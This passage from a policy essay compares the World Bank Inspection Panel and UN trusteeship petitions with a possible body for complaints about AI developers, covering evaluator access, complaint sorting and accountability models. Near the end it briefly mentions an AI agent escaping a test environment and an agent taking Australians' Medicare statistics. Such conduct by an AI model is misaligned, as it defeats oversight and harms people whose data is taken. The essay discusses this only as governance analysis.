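A developer that expects a damaging formal finding, followed by lawsuits, may volunteer less information and take longer to settle. The Bank offers mediation before each investigation, and if the complainants and the government reach an agreement, the Panel closes the case without deciding whether the Bank broke its rules. In Cambodia, IFC's Board rejected the finding in favour of the 18 complainants, but they are still due to get a facilitator to help them with matters such as restructuring their loans.

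Such settlements can leave out others with the same problem. According to CAO, the Board told it to suspend its other cases about consumer protection in microfinance and to take no new ones until the directors had discussed the policy. Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia* (2026) quotes the organization's Asia director as saying that millions of Cambodians are in debt to microfinance lenders. Few of them can expect a facilitator, and they have no accepted finding to rely on. A body that handles AI complaints could let an individual settle and still publish a finding if the same model was likely to harm other people.

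### Inspectors should not depend on the developer for timing and access

When the General Assembly wanted a special mission to Togoland, France refused, and the Trusteeship Council had to add the inquiry to a regular visit. The Panel has a similar weakness because it needs a country's consent to inspect there and an invitation to return and check how management consulted people about the action plan.

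The Panel has much more freedom inside the Bank. The World Bank resolution gives the Panel access to all relevant records and to all staff who may have information, so the managers under investigation do not choose its witnesses. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps a list of employees whom Apollo Research's evaluators may approach. Evaluators should be able to decide when to look and whom to question.

OpenAI and Anthropic let evaluators in voluntarily, so an evaluator who insisted on complete freedom might get no access at all. That is a good reason for evaluators to accept imperfect terms for now, but a much weaker reason for legislators to let developers set the terms permanently. The World Bank's Inspection Panel got its right to see the Bank's files from the Bank's directors, not from the managers whose projects it examines. The European Commission can already demand documents from a developer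 and test its models.

### Sorting rules should come before the complaints

The Trusteeship Council decided how to classify some 33,000 communications from the Cameroons after they had arrived, and a year later it applied a new method to petitions already waiting for examination. A body for AI complaints should publish its categories and deadlines before it opens, and let people challenge how it classifies their complaints. It should expect many complaints from the start, because one faulty model could affect users in many countries on the same day. People could also use AI to write complaints in bulk, which would make the number of complaints an even poorer measure of opinion than the number of letters was in Togoland.

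Fixed rules tend to suit the harms they were written to address. The Panel does not accept a complaint from only one person. That makes sense for a dam, which usually affects a whole community, but it would exclude a person who received dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. The task force also found the Panel's conditions more complex and restrictive than those of comparable bodies, and the Panel has had too few cases to show how they would work with a large number of complaints.

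The complaints body could deal with this by changing its rules openly and applying the changes only to future complaints. It would also need to handle repeated complaints better than the UN, which gave widely shared demands no separate answer. If a thousand people report the same fault, staff could check a random sample of the reports and, if those prove accurate, give the fault priority.

### Where the comparison fails

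These rules assume that someone has the authority to supervise AI developers on behalf of the people they affect. The Trusteeship Council had the authority to supervise trustees because each one governed under an agreement with the United Nations. No comparable body was a party to the promises that OpenAI and Anthropic made to humanity.

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) distinguishes two models of accountability. In the participation model, the people affected by an action are entitled to hold the powerful to account. In the delegation model, that right belongs to those who entrusted them with power. Trustees answered mainly to other states, which fits the delegation model, though petitions gave inhabitants a little participation. The delegation model fits AI developers poorly because humanity never entrusted them with anything. Their investors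 did, but investors may want something quite different from what the public wants.

The participation model has its own problem of deciding who is affected. The people of Western Samoa were identifiable because they lived in one place and had recognised leaders. Humanity includes people who use AI, people who avoid it and people who are not yet born, and their interests can conflict. A user may want a chatbot to refuse fewer requests, while someone who has never used one may want stricter limits because a stranger could use it to plan a crime.

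Narrower rules on who may complain would solve part of this problem. The Panel requires complainants to show that a particular project has harmed them or is likely to, and a body for AI complaints could require the same for a particular system. But this would not help future people, who cannot complain. Someone would have to act for them. Under the World Bank's rules, one of the Bank's directors can ask the Panel for an investigation in special cases, even if no affected person has complained. Similarly, an AI supervisor could open inquiries on its own initiative, although it would have to guess what future people would want.

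Trusteeship was also supposed to end in self-government or independence, so petitioners could accuse a trustee of moving too slowly. A company can promise to benefit humanity without intending or agreeing to hand over control of its models, so people could not accuse it of being slow to do so. A call for the public to eventually control the most powerful AI systems would be a political demand and would not follow from the companies' promises.

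AI developers do not govern people as trustees did. Britain sent police to move the Meru off their land, whereas someone who dislikes ChatGPT can usually stop using it. The difference is smaller for people who never chose to deal with a developer. Australians, for example, could not have protected their Medicare statistics from OpenAI's agent by cancelling a subscription.

Finally, developers have better reasons for secrecy than the mandatory powers, which feared for their prestige and warned of agitators. A full public account of how an AI agent escaped from a test environment could help someone repeat the attack, and a report on a model's knowledge of biological weapons could itself be dangerous. A complaints body would therefore have to hear some evidence in private and delay publishing parts of its reports.

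But a developer could also use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing mistake, so the supervisor should decide what to withhold. Complainants can still have some access to confidential material. The Panel lets them read its full report at the Bank's local office over two days, after they sign a confidentiality agreement. The Bank then publishes the report within two weeks of the Board's meeting.

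### Would courts, regulators and elections work better?

Many of these difficulties would disappear if people relied on ordinary institutions instead of a petition body. A court can make a developer produce evidence and pay compensation. A regulator can inspect a company before anyone is hurt, and voters can replace a government that regulates badly. A petition body might even do harm if it let politicians claim they had dealt with AI when they had only given people a place to send complaints.

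The colonial record strongly supports this view. Inhabitants of mandates and trust territories petitioned the League of Nations and the United Nations largely because they had no vote in the country that governed them and often could not trust its courts. The exiled Samoan leaders, for instance, owed their return to New Zealand's voters, not to the League. Someone who can vote for the legislators who regulate an AI developer, or sue the developer in a fair court, has less need to petition.

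American AI companies can affect people in Kenya or Cambodia, who cannot vote for California's attorney general. They could sue in the United States, but a lawsuit is expensive and requires a recognised legal injury. In the European Union, only companies that build on a developer's general-purpose model have a right to complain about it to the AI Office. The Bank Information Center argues that the World Bank's complaint bodies are often the only way for communities to seek a remedy. This is plausible for people who live far from Washington and have little influence over their own government.

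A petition body could work alongside several of the seven types of accountability mechanism that Grant and Keohane identify. It could investigate complaints from people whom courts and regulators overlook, then pass its findings to an authority with the power to punish the developer. A Californian who has lost money would usually do better to sue, but a petition body would be more useful to someone in a country where OpenAI has many users and the government has little power over the company.
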